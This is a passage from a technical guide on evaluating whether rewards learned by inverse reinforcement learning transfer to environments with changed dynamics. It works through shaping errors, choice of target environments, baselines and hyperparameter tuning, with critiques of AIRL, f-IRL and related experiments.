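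Disabled legs add a second distortion. The simulator ignores commands to a disabled motor, but the reward formula still penalizes them. The oracle learns to send those motors nothing. A state-only reward gives a policy no incentive to do the same, and any commands it sends them lower its score without affecting its movement. In the standard Ant, each leg has two motors, commands lie between −1 and 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5. Uniformly random commands to four disabled motors would therefore lower the score by an average of 0.5 × 4 × 1/3, or about 0.67 per step, and by about 667 over an episode of 1,000 steps. In Gui and Doshi's two ant targets, TraIRL scores about 450 and 430 points below the expert. If their ants used the standard settings, commands to disabled motors could in principle account for both gaps.

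Penalizing commands that do nothing isn't part of what people mean by running forwards efficiently, so on a strict reading the ant fails the third check. Experimenters can repair the reward by penalizing only commands to motors that work. If they want to keep the original formula, they can train a second oracle in the target environment on the state-dependent part of the true reward, and score it by the full formula. Its score is a practical ceiling for state-only rewards. If such an oracle had scored about 130 in Fu and colleagues' experiment, their learned reward would have done as well as could be expected of a state-only reward. With a score of 300, most of the gap would have come from the learned reward or the training on it.

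Shrinking the legs can also interfere with the reward by ending episodes early. The standard Ant ends an episode when the torso's height leaves a fixed range, which its designers chose for legs of normal length. A robot with shorter legs may leave that range while crawling well. The resized robots in ODRL need to be checked for this problem too, whereas changing the friction does not alter the robot's proportions.

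Gui and Doshi's environments pass the second check, as their experts score well in every main target. Their tables don't show whether the environments pass the first, because they include no policy carried over unchanged. The Half Cheetah needs that comparison most, because its target is the healthy robot. A gait learned with one dead leg might still work when the leg recovers, or commands that had no effect on the dead leg might now disrupt the robot's movement. Single-source rewards score low after a change of disabled leg, but this doesn't show how a copied policy would score, since a poor reward can do worse than a copied policy, as the state-action reward may have done in the maze. Two more runs per target, one with each source policy, would show whether the environments pass the first check.

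## Choosing a change that can expose a wrong reward

A target environment can pass all three admission checks and still fail to expose a wrong reward. Whether it exposes the error depends on what is wrong with the reward and which transitions the experimenters change, and the size of the change is a poor predictor.

### Large changes that miss the error

In the three-state example, the true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, while the shaped reward is +0.9 for action a and −0.9 for action b. When the experimenters swap the effects of the two actions, an agent that maximizes the shaped reward earns the lowest possible true reward.

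The same reward passes if action a slips to B one time in five while b works as before, because a remains the better choice. It even passes if a slips 95% of the time, because a round trip by a then yields −0.9 on average, which is still better than the certain −1 from b.

A learned reward may also contain only part of the shaping. With potentials of 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B, the reward is +0.36 for a, −0.36 for b, +0.6 for returning from A and −0.6 for returning from B. It fits the source demonstrations as well as the other two rewards. The table gives the true return of the policy each reward produces. The policy produced by the fully shaped reward always takes action a, so its column also gives the true return of a copied policy.

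| Target environment | Oracle | Fully shaped reward, or copied policy | 40% shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a slips 20% of the time | 2.84 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| a slips 95% of the time | −4.26 | −4.26 | −4.26 |
| a and b both slip 60% of the time | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| a and b swapped | 4.74 | −4.74 | 4.74 |

The swap is the most drastic change possible to these two actions, and it passes the admission checks, but it does not reveal that the 40% shaped reward is wrong. Under the swap, that reward matches the oracle and beats the copied policy by 9.47. The error shows up under a milder change, in which both actions slip 60% of the time.

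A short calculation explains why. Let P be the source dynamics, P′ the target dynamics and Φ the potential that has found its way into the learned reward. The frozen shaping term uses the average potential of the next state under P, where correct shaping would use the average under P′. The difference is

e(s, a) = γ × (average of Φ(s′) under P − average of Φ(s′) under P′)

Correct shaping doesn't affect the optimal policy, so optimizing the frozen reward in the target is equivalent to optimizing the true reward plus e. The target can reveal that the reward is wrong only if e is large enough to change the best action.

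If a slips with probability p, b slips with probability q, and c is the share of shaping in the reward, then per visit to S the true advantage of b over a is 1.8(p + q − 1), while the error e favors a by 1.8c(p + q). For the 40% shaped reward under the swap (p = q = 1), the true advantage is 1.8 and the error is 1.44, so the new policy correctly takes b. When both actions slip 60% of the time, the true advantage is 0.36 and the error is 0.86, so the new policy wrongly takes a. A larger change increases the error, but it can increase the true advantage of the right action even more.

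The most sensitive targets are therefore those in which the right action is only slightly better. But the penalty for a wrong choice is then smaller (1.89 in the sensitive target, compared with 9.47 under the swap), so experimenters need more runs to tell it from noise.

If the learned reward is wrong because shaping has turned it into the advantage function, any target that passes the first admission check exposes it. Re-optimizing that reward gives back the copied policy under any dynamics. This would explain why the state-action version of AIRL scored about the same as the copied policy in the maze.

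### What demonstrations leave undetermined

A reward for a problem with 16 states and 4 actions is a list of 64 numbers. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes which changes to such a list demonstrations cannot reveal. They are the functions of the form

Φ(s) − γ × (average of Φ(s′) under P)

Each state has one free potential, so these functions form a 16-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional space of rewards. The result assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, that the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, and that every policy visits every state. With less information, the learner can determine less of the reward.

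The undetermined subspace depends on the transition dynamics P. A target environment can expose a reward error only if the error lies outside that environment's own undetermined subspace, because an error inside it is shaping that doesn't change which policies are optimal there. Researchers have proposed several conditions under which little or nothing about the reward remains undetermined.

The decomposability condition of Fu and colleagues, which links all states through shared predecessors, is enough to identify a state-only reward when transitions are deterministic. It is too weak when transitions are random. Suppose an environment has two states, and every action in either state leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 otherwise. Either state can follow either state, so the condition holds. But the actions have no effect, so every state-only reward fits the demonstrator,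 including the negative of the true one. The proof assumes that all possible next states have the same potential, which holds only for deterministic transitions.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy. They claim that a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if this matrix minus the identity matrix has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. They assume that the true reward is state-only and that the discount is close to 1. The two-state environment also satisfies the rank condition, so the claim can't be right as stated. The matrix averages over the demonstrator's actions, which removes the differences between actions that identify the reward.

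Zhang and colleagues also argue that their condition almost always holds in large environments. They model the unknown transition probabilities as random draws, with all distributions over next states equally likely, and support the argument with simulations of environments with 900 and 2,500 states. A robot's dynamics don't fit this model, because a robot can reach only nearby states in one step. Their extension to environments with obstacles covers only a limited number of obstacles.

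Experimenters who know the transition table can check for this ambiguity. In each state, they subtract one action's next-state probabilities from those of every other action, then stack the differences from all states as rows of one matrix. If the matrix has rank |S| − 1, only a constant potential has the same average over next states under every action in every state, and the demonstrator's exact policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant.

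**Unrestricted rewards.** Skalse and Abate prove that, in their framework, no learning method can guarantee that a reward transfers to arbitrary dynamics. They assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data from one environment, and rewards that may depend on the next state. Their demonstrator follows one of three standard models: it acts optimally, makes worse errors less often, or maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. They require the learned reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. They acknowledge that the result may not hold for a restricted class of rewards. The result also covers changes to the discount, so experimenters testing only a change in dynamics should re-optimize with the source environment's discount.

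**Demonstrations from two environments.** If the same reward drives demonstrators under two different dynamics, the demonstrations cannot rule out reward errors that lie in both undetermined subspaces, but they rule out all others. If the two subspaces share only constant rewards, the demonstrations determine a state-action reward up to a constant, which is enough for transfer to any dynamics. The usual way to check this is to write each subspace as a matrix with one column per state, put the two matrices side by side, and see whether the combined matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The result again assumes exact knowledge of both policies.

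With a finite number of demonstrations, the rank condition can hold without ruling out a badly wrong reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards* gives a counterexample based on the two-state environment above, with a reward of 1 in state 1 and a discount of 0.9. In a second environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.25, except one action in state 0, which does so with probability 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but when β is tiny, the opposite of the true reward explains both demonstrators' behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, that reward leads to a suboptimality of about 4.81, on a scale where staying in state 1 forever is worth 10.

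*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds for transfer from one source environment to one known target. Demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined in the reward, and the paper fixes these numbers by assuming the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. If the assumed averages are wrong, the method will estimate the wrong reward. The bounds also require the data to cover the states and actions that the relevant policies visit.

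### Measuring the change

*Total variation* is the obvious measure of how much the dynamics have changed. For a given state and action, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of each next state. It ranges from 0 to 1, and experimenters can report its maximum or its average over all state-action pairs.

Total variation limits the error that frozen shaping can cause: e(s, a) is at most γ times the total variation times the gap between the highest and lowest potentials. But total variation doesn't depend on which states the probability moves between, and moving it between two states with the same potential causes no error. In the three-state example, making action a slip 95% of the time gives a maximum total variation of 0.95 but exposes neither shaped reward, while making both actions slip 60% of the time gives a maximum of only 0.6 and exposes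 both.

The average ranks those two changes correctly but misranks others. Suppose the agent stays in A or B for another step nine times out of ten and receives that state's reward each time. The average total variation over the four state-action pairs is then 0.45, compared with 0.3 when both actions slip, but a is still the right choice and both shaped rewards pass the test.

*Principal angles* compare the undetermined subspaces instead. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. Constant rewards belong to both subspaces, so the first angle is always zero. If the second is also zero, the two environments leave some other error undetermined.

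*Towards the Transferability of Rewards* proves that demonstrations from both environments yield a reward that transfers to any dynamics if the second angle is large enough. It also proves that a reward learned in one environment transfers to the other if the largest angle is small enough. A target with a small largest angle is therefore a poor test.

In the three-state example, the largest angles for the four rows of the table are about 6°, 39°, 52° and 84°. They rank the changes correctly for the fully shaped reward. But the 40% shaped reward passes at 84° and fails at 52°, because the angle doesn't measure how much better the right action is in the target. The angles also treat errors in all directions as equally likely, although a learned reward is more likely to contain some potentials than others.

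Neither measure is directly available in a physics simulator, because the simulator computes a next state and doesn't list probabilities. If it is deterministic, total variation is 1 wherever the next states differ at all, so a 1% change in gravity looks as large as a 50% change. Principal angles require a matrix with a row for every state-action pair, and dividing each of the ant's 27 observations into only ten intervals would give 10²⁷ states.

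Experimenters can still estimate e for a potential they suspect by putting the source and target simulators in the same state, applying the same action, and comparing the potentials of the two next states. The value function of a policy trained on the true reward in the source is a natural candidate, since shaping by that function produces the advantage.

### An experiment with controlled differences

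Villin and colleagues tested how the choice of dynamics affects transfer in environments small enough to compute the angles. Their learner chooses the environment for each demonstration. It first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one expected to reveal the most about the most uncertain parts of the reward.

The suboptimality in a new environment provably has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from reward directions that none of the training environments reveal, and no number of demonstrations reduces it. Its size depends on how sensitive the new environment's optimal policy is to those directions. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that is linear in known features, and a demonstrator whose degree of randomness the learner knows. An experimenter can use this result to design a test by looking for target environments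 whose optimal policies are sensitive to the reward directions that the source environment doesn't reveal.

The main experiment used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. For each of 20 random seeds, an evolutionary search built sets of ten deterministic training environments of four types:

- In *equivalent* sets, all the principal angles are zero, so rewards transfer perfectly.
- In *similar* sets, the second angle is zero but the largest averages 56°.
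- In *uniformly diverse* sets, the search aimed for a second angle of 45° between every pair.
- In *arbitrarily diverse* sets, it aimed for 60° and rewarded uneven differences between environments.

The search fell well short of its targets. The second angle averages about 2° in the uniformly diverse sets and 33° in the arbitrarily diverse sets. On this measure, the uniformly diverse sets hardly differ from the similar sets.

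On the equivalent sets, all the methods, including behavioral cloning, performed about the same. This result is mainly a check on the setup. As Villin and colleagues describe it, the search starts from ten copies of one environment, which already meet the target for an equivalent set, so the dynamics may not have changed.

For the two diverse types, they also tested the methods in 1,000 new environments with random transitions, after 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst suboptimality across those environments, multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and standard errors are at most 0.42.

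| Method | Demonstrations come from | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | Chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | Chosen environments | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | Chosen environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learning, fixed dynamics | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
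| GAIL | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioral cloning | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | Several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Behavioral cloning did better than reward learning from one fixed environment in both columns, even though a policy was re-optimized for the learned reward in every new environment while the cloned policy ran unchanged. The reward-learning algorithm starts from a reward of zero and never changes it in undetermined directions, so the learned reward lacks any part of the true reward that lies in those directions. Re-optimization then exploits this incomplete reward. These are worst-case results, and the averages might rank the two methods differently.

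With demonstrations from several environments, reward learning easily beat cloning on the uniformly diverse sets. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, reward learning that took each environment in turn barely beat cloning, at 19.59 against 20.01. RIME's single policy came fairly close to the best learned rewards in the first column, so a robust imitation method can be a much harder baseline to beat than a cloned policy. The table has no row for a random policy, so it shows how the methods rank but not what share of the achievable return each one lost.

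The sets with the larger second angle led to worse transfer for every method, which suggests that experimenters shouldn't rely on an average angle alone to choose environments. The result doesn't refute the theorem about large angles, because the sets also differ in other ways. For instance, the search creates variety partly by redirecting transitions to the starting state, which may give several actions the same effect and so reveal less about the reward.

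The environment-design row shows an earlier method by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024). According to Villin and colleagues, it looks for dynamics in which the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst and requests the next demonstration there. Buening and colleagues found that this gave more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random environments did, but they offered no theoretical guarantee. In the new comparison, the method did better than taking each environment in turn on the arbitrarily diverse sets and slightly worse on the uniformly diverse ones. It also takes a lot of computation, because each choice requires solving many reinforcement-learning problems. A tester could run the same search with the reward frozen and use the environment it finds as a target.

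Villin and colleagues ran a second experiment in mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. Each set had 100 mazes with the same starting cell and the same three goals, and the agent earned a reward by waiting at a goal. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same suboptimality with 20 demonstrations as taking mazes in turn did with 100. Choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than taking them in turn.

About a third of the mazes were unsolvable, and the active method often chose them. When walls cut off every goal but leave open space, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another. Such a maze helps in learning a reward, but its return can't be used to test one because even the oracle cannot reach a goal.

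### Building a target against the shaping

Blocking a path can expose shaping in a learned reward, but how much depends on the length of the detour. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away, in undiscounted episodes of 100 steps. The learned reward is the true reward plus c times a shaping term based on distance to the goal, so it adds c for each action that brought the agent one step closer in the source environment. The experimenters then put a wall across the agent's next step, leaving a 20-step detour that was also open in the source.

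If the agent pushes against the wall, the frozen reward still includes the progress bonus at every step, for a total of −100 + 100c. The 20-step detour earns −20 + 10c. Pushing is better only if c exceeds 0.89, so a reward with 80% of the full shaping would pass the test in this target. With a 60-step detour, the threshold falls to 0.44. The longer detour exposes more errors, but an agent that fails loses only 40 points of true reward instead of 80.

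A procedure for choosing a set of targets follows from these results.

1. Include the unchanged source environment as a control. If re-optimization fails there, the problem isn't the change in dynamics.
2. Make some rewards that are wrong on purpose. Train a value function on the true reward in the source, then add 25%, 50% and 100% of the corresponding shaping to the true reward. In a simulator, a copy of the source environment can supply the next state that the frozen term needs. Add a reward that is high only along the demonstrator's path.
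3. List candidate changes of several kinds and sizes, and drop those that fail the admission checks.
4. Build at least one target to contradict the shaping. Find the actions that the source's value function credits most, make them lead somewhere worse, and leave an alternative that is only moderately better.
5. Build another target in which the outcome the demonstrator always reached is unavailable. Shaping has little to do with this one. It tests whether the reward ranks the remaining outcomes correctly.
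6. Optimize the deliberately wrong rewards in every candidate, and record which ones score clearly below the oracle. A target in which all of them pass can't support a claim of recovery. If several targets catch only the same errors, they add little to each other.
7. Fix the list before anyone sees how the learned reward scores on it. A target found later by searching for this reward's weaknesses is also worth running, but its score belongs in a separate column, since the search selected it for failure.

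## Choosing and tuning the baselines

After choosing the target environments, experimenters have to decide which baseline scores to compare with the learned reward's score. Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a good result, but only if the competing methods had comparable data, optimizers and tuning. Published tests have often used sensible baselines without meeting this condition.

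### What each comparison answers

| Comparison | What it tells the experimenters |
|---|---|
| Random policy | How much return the environment gives away for nothing |
| Policy trained in the target on a constant reward | How much return comes from merely learning to survive there |
| Policy transfer, by cloning or GAIL | Whether the change in dynamics makes a new policy necessary |
| Policy trained to be robust to varied dynamics | Whether one good policy would have made the reward unnecessary |
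| GAIL discriminator reused as a reward | Whether a method designed to extract a reward adds anything |
| State-action version of the same method | Whether leaving out the actions made the difference |
| Another inverse method | Whether the new method improves on existing ones |
| Oracle | How much return the same optimizer can reach with the true reward |

The random policy takes the least work to run of these baselines, but many papers leave it out. Fu and colleagues' results for the maze and the ant don't include one, so we can't tell whether the −31.2 for their state-action reward in the maze is better than a random policy's score.

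A robust policy needs experience of several environments, so a fair comparison uses a reward learned from the same environments. A robust policy can be a strong baseline, as RIME was in one of Villin and colleagues' two comparisons.

A reused discriminator should be a weak baseline in theory, and Luo and colleagues confirmed part of the theory on the Half Cheetah. They trained a policy on the true reward, saved its behaviour at every stage of training, and scored it with discriminators from a separate GAIL run. The final discriminator gave more reward to the policy's poor early behaviour than to its good late behaviour.

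In the same researchers' transfer test, however, a dedicated inverse method sometimes did even worse. They trained new policies under 20 gravity settings, drawn at random from 5.3 to 18 m/s², and counted how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether an update had improved the policy. On the Half Cheetah, the GAIL discriminator agreed with the true reward 63% of the time and state-only AIRL only 29%. On the Hopper the figures were 70% and 56%, but on the ant AIRL did better, with 57% to the discriminator's 26%. Training the GAIL discriminator on all past behaviour, instead of only the latest, raised its figure on the ant to 65% but lowered it on the Half Cheetah to 33%. Experimenters who include only one version of this baseline may therefore pick a weak one by accident.

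Comparing state-only and state-action rewards is informative only if both versions learned the source task and differ only in the reward's inputs. The state-only version doesn't always do better. In the gravity test, state-only AIRL agreed with the true reward more often than state-action AIRL on three robots, but less often on the Half Cheetah (29% against 51%).

### Why beating a copied policy proves little

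Many papers rely on a comparison with policy transfer to show that a learned reward transfers. This comparison favours the learned reward for two reasons unrelated to its quality. First, the experimenters chose a target environment in which the copied policy fails, so the baseline is easy to beat. Second, the policy trained on the learned reward is trained in the target environment, often for a million steps, while the copied policy gets no training there.

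Suppose a walking robot's true reward per step is its forward speed plus 1 for staying upright, and an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. After a change to its legs, the copied policy walks at speed 1 and falls after 40 steps, for a return of 80. The oracle walks at speed 2 for all 1,000 steps and gets 3,000. A policy trained on a constant reward of +1 per step, which requires no demonstrations, learns to stand still and gets 1,000. That is 920 more than policy transfer gets.

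Learned rewards can benefit in the same way. A common form of the GAIL reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator. This reward is positive at every step, so it encourages survival even if the discriminator has learned nothing. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns about this bias and its opposite, in which a reward that is always negative encourages the agent to end the episode. Training on a constant reward with the same sign as the learned one shows how much of the score this effect can explain.

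Luo and colleagues argue that their method's policies adapted to the new gravity, rather than mimicking the demonstrator, because they did no worse than the transferred policy. But policies that mimicked the demonstrator could just as easily match the transferred policy. Their better evidence is that the return curves came close to the oracle's.

### The f-IRL transfer table

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) repeated the disabled-ant test with a new inverse method, f-IRL. f-IRL adjusts a state-only reward until the policy that optimizes it visits states in the same proportions as the demonstrator. Its closest competitor was MaxEnt IRL, an older method that raises the reward of demonstrated trajectories and lowers that of trajectories its own policy produces.

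Ni and colleagues wanted all the methods to use the same optimizer, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), so they rebuilt AIRL, which Fu and colleagues had run with TRPO. The rebuilt version imitated poorly. With 16 demonstrations, it reached 1% of the demonstrator's return on the Hopper, 19% on the Half Cheetah, and nothing on the Walker2d (a two-legged robot) or the standard ant. One variant of f-IRL reached between 84% and 94% on the same four robots. The rebuilt AIRL also fell short of the published transfer result on Fu and colleagues' own ant.

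Ni and colleagues disclose this in an appendix and use the published number instead, so their transfer table combines runs from two laboratories.

| Entry | Return on the disabled ant | Origin | Optimizer in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, policy transfer | −29.9 | Fu and colleagues | None |
| AIRL | 130.3 | Fu and colleagues | TRPO |
| MaxEnt IRL | 145.5 | New run | SAC |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | New run | SAC |
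| Ground-truth reward | 315.5 | Not stated, but identical to Fu and colleagues' oracle | TRPO, if the number is theirs |

The only like-for-like comparison is between MaxEnt IRL and the new method, f-IRL, which scores 4.4 points lower. f-IRL scores 10.8 points higher than AIRL, but that difference could come from the reward, the optimizer or the demonstrations, which Ni and colleagues collected from their own demonstrator. They report 16 demonstrations in one appendix and 32 in another, and say they don't know how many Fu and colleagues used.

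The ceiling is a bigger problem, because an oracle should use the same kind of optimizer as the learned rewards, and 315.5 appears to be a TRPO score. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that SAC, trained on the true reward of the disabled ant, averaged 1,089 over ten seeds. f-IRL's return of 141.1 is 45% of the TRPO score and 13% of the SAC score. The 13% is rough, since the two laboratories' versions of the task may differ, but f-IRL's reward clearly looks much less successful when the oracle uses the same optimizer.

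The GAIL entry seems to be a copying error. In Fu and colleagues' results, GAIL scores −29.9 in the maze and −58.8 on the disabled ant. The error makes GAIL's policy look 28.9 points better than it was but doesn't affect the ranking.

In a second table in the appendix, f-IRL's score rises to 232.5 and every other entry stays the same. Ni and colleagues conclude that f-IRL beats the baselines by a large margin when it has more demonstrations. But the new score comes from the best seed, with up to 50 demonstrations, and they did not rerun MaxEnt IRL under those conditions. The increase may be due to the extra demonstrations, to picking the best seed, or to both.

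### Three attempts to run AIRL with Soft Actor-Critic

It is hard to tell why the rebuilt AIRL failed. Ni and colleagues say they tuned it at great length, but not how many settings they tried. Their final settings include a separate learning rate and replay-buffer size for some of the robots, but the same entropy weight for all of them. This weight, which sets how strongly SAC favors randomness relative to reward, was 1 for AIRL and 0.2 for f-IRL. A weight of 1 fits the theory behind AIRL, but if the learned rewards are small, it may train the policy more to act randomly than to do the task.

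*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combined AIRL with SAC in the same year and got good imitation on all four standard robots. AIRL usually trains its policy on f − log π, where f is the learned reward plus its shaping term and π is the policy's probability for the action. The − log π term already acts as a bonus for randomness, and SAC adds another. A version that trained the policy directly on the output of a reward network that took only the state as input did much better in a trial on the ant. The learned reward then transferred to the changed maze, with large differences between seeds, but failed on the disabled ant.

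A third attempt led to a more interesting result. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the usual training signal and compared SAC with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that learns only from fresh experience. They call the two versions SAC-AIRL and PPO-AIRL. In the source environments, SAC-AIRL learned faster and imitated better. They then transferred the learned rewards to new environments, with five seeds for each of these pairs:

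| Source | Target | Demonstrator's return in the source | Source steps, SAC-AIRL | Source steps, PPO-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Right | PointMaze-Left | −7.73 | 1.5 million | 5 million |
| PointMaze-Right | PointMaze-Multi (more barriers) | −7.73 | 1.5 million | 5 million |
| PointMaze-Double | PointMaze-Multi (one more barrier) | −10.61 | 1.5 million | 5 million |
| Ant | Ant with disabled legs | 2,519.14 | 3 million | 10 million |
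| Ant | Ant with legs twice as long | 2,519.14 | 3 million | 10 million |

Zhang and Zhou retrained a policy on each frozen reward with both SAC and PPO, for a million steps, which helps distinguish a bad reward from a bad optimizer. The SAC-AIRL rewards led to poor policies with both algorithms, so the rewards themselves were probably at fault. The PPO-AIRL rewards worked best with SAC, coming close to the SAC oracle in all five targets. They also did well with PPO in the first pair. Zhang and Zhou therefore recommend learning the reward with PPO-AIRL, then optimizing it in the target with SAC. They present the transfer returns only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

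Their explanation is less convincing than their experiment. They argue that SAC's entropy bonus leaves a trace of the source environment in the reward. If the true reward r depends only on the state, SAC-AIRL learns

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γαE[log π*(a′|s′)],

where f is any function of the state, α is the entropy weight and π* is the optimal policy for the true reward without an entropy bonus. The last term depends on the source dynamics, and PPO-AIRL's formula lacks it. But in a finite environment with a single best action in each state, π* takes that action with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the extra term vanishes. PPO-AIRL isn't free of an entropy bonus either, because its training signal, f − log π, contains one.

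Two simpler explanations have not been ruled out. PPO-AIRL trained for more than three times as many steps in the source, because Zhang and Zhou ran each version until its imitation had converged. Also, because SAC learns so quickly, its discriminator may be trained on relatively little of the clumsy behaviour that a new policy will produce at first in the target. Running both versions for the same number of steps and saving the reward at several points would help test these explanations.

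It is also not entirely clear which function they froze. Their pseudocode passes the entire training signal to the target, including the shaping term and −log π for the old policy, whereas Fu and colleagues' method transfers only the reward network. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the frozen reward penalized actions that the old policy favored.

| Attempt to combine AIRL with SAC | Imitation in the source | Transfer to a changed maze | Transfer to the disabled ant |
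|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Failed on most robots | Not reported | Worse than the published result |
| *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Good on standard robots | Worked, with high variance | Failed |
| Zhang and Zhou | Better than with PPO | Poor | Poor |

"AIRL with SAC" evidently refers to several different baselines, and a new method can easily beat one version and lose to another. A team that rebuilds a baseline should reproduce its published source score with the original optimizer before changing the optimizer. If the score then collapses, the team knows that the new optimizer caused it.

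### What to tune on

Every inverse method has settings that someone must choose, such as learning rates, network sizes, penalty weights, when to stop training and which network output to freeze. Choosing them by the return in the target environment gives the method information it isn't supposed to have, because each return reveals something about the true reward. A learned reward is useful because nobody can write down the true one.

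In the three-state example, suppose one setting produces the fully shaped reward and another produces the 40% shaped reward. An experimenter who tunes on the target with swapped actions will keep the second setting, because its reward matches the oracle there. But that reward is also wrong, so the experimenter has chosen one that transfers only by chance.

Even when all the settings are equally good, picking the best score exaggerates the result. If scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 50 points, the best of 20 will be about 93 points above the true average, and the best of five about 58. A method with 20 trials would appear 35 points better than an equally good method with five. In the f-IRL table, the gap between f-IRL and AIRL is less than a third of that. Running the winning setting again with new seeds removes this exaggeration, but the setting was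 still chosen using information from the target returns.

| Criterion | What the experimenters need | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Target return | The true reward in the target | Selects rewards that work by chance in that target |
| Source return | The true reward in the source | Can't distinguish rewards that lead to the same source behaviour |
| Imitation loss | Demonstrations | Has the same blind spot, and a weak discriminator can make the loss look good |
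| Return under held-out dynamics | The true reward in further environments | Misses errors that those environments don't expose |
| Results on other tasks | The true reward in those tasks | Good settings for one task may be bad for another |

Selection by source return is common. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chose its version of the reward by the true return on the intact ant, with a single seed. This avoids using the target environment for selection, but several experiments suggest that source performance is a poor guide to transfer. In Zhang and Zhou's comparison, the method that imitated better produced the worse reward. Gui and Doshi's smoothness penalty improved transfer at a weight that lowered source scores. Luo and colleagues use a penalty to keep information about the next state out of the reward. Without this penalty, the Half Cheetah could still learn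 from the reward under the original gravity, but learned nothing under changed gravity.

Imitation loss measures how closely the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrations, so it doesn't require the true reward. In low dimensions, experimenters can measure it directly. For a robot arm with two joints, Ni and colleagues estimated the distance between the actual and desired distributions of fingertip positions, using 30,000 samples of the agent's states and 10,000 from the desired distribution. Such estimates are much less reliable for an ant, whose state has many dimensions. The discriminator's error rate is easier to obtain but ambiguous, because an error rate of 50% may mean that the policy imitates perfectly or that the discriminator can't tell good behaviour from bad.

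A chapter of Hussenot's doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning* (2022), examines how to choose settings for imitation learning without access to the reward. It studies proxy metrics and the transfer of settings from other tasks, for behavioral cloning, adversarial imitation and a method that minimizes a distance between the agent's behavior and the demonstrations. One of the metrics uses random network distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on known data. The trained network's errors tend to be large on unfamiliar data, so they can indicate how far a policy has strayed from the demonstrations.

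Both approaches are ways to find a policy that imitates well. A reward-transfer test needs a hyperparameter setting whose learned reward still works when the dynamics change, and no measure of behaviour in the source environment can guarantee that. In the three-state example, a proxy metric could not distinguish between the true reward and the two shaped ones, so the choice among them would be random.

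Validating under held-out dynamics can work better, as long as they are separate from the final targets. In the same example, validating where both actions slip 60% of the time identifies the true reward, but validating under the swap leaves it tied with the 40% shaped reward. The deliberately wrong rewards from the previous section can therefore also help in choosing validation environments.

This approach supports only a weaker claim. Experimenters who score validation runs by the true reward can say that the method transfers after tuning on related dynamics, but not that demonstrations alone were enough. They could replace the true reward with demonstrations from the validation environments, but then a fair competitor could also train on those demonstrations, which may be a better use of them. To support the stronger claim, experimenters can tune on a different task, such as the Half Cheetah,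 and use the same settings for the ant.

Experimenters can also tune the test instead of the method. After its reward failed on the disabled ant, *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggested that the leg sizes might have favored AIRL, and that tuning the change in body shape might make the new algorithm work. Varying the body is a good way to find out where a reward fails, but if experimenters adjust the target environment until the method succeeds, the final score has the same flaw as the score of a method tuned on the target.

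### A tuning rule and a worked budget

1. **Give every method the same number of trials.** A trial is one complete choice of settings, including the stopping point and the form of the reward. Each method's published settings should be among its trials.
2. **Count development as tuning.** Ni and colleagues say that they spent little time on f-IRL's settings. But they also changed its update rule, mixing in demonstrated trajectories, after finding that the original learned slowly. The designers of a new method have usually made many such choices before the official search begins, and the baselines need a comparable allowance.
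3. **Write down the selection criterion before opening the target.** This includes how to break ties and what to do if every trial of a method fails.
4. **Tune the re-optimization algorithm once, on the true reward in the validation environments.** Then use the same settings for all the learned rewards and the oracle.
5. **Train the chosen setting again with new seeds, then open the target.** If anyone changes a setting afterwards, the new score is exploratory and belongs in a separate table.
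6. **Publish all the trials.** The list should include crashes, abandoned runs and baselines that the team couldn't reproduce.

Suppose a team compares four ways of obtaining a reward for the ant: its own method, state-only AIRL, MaxEnt IRL and a reused GAIL discriminator. The team has two validation environments and three targets. Learning a reward takes 3 million steps, and re-optimizing it takes 1 million. Each method gets 20 settings.

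| Stage, for one method | Runs | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learn rewards in the source: 20 settings × 2 seeds | 40 | 120 million |
| Re-optimize for validation: 5 settings × 2 seeds × 2 environments | 20 | 20 million |
| Learn rewards again with the chosen setting: 5 new seeds | 5 | 15 million |
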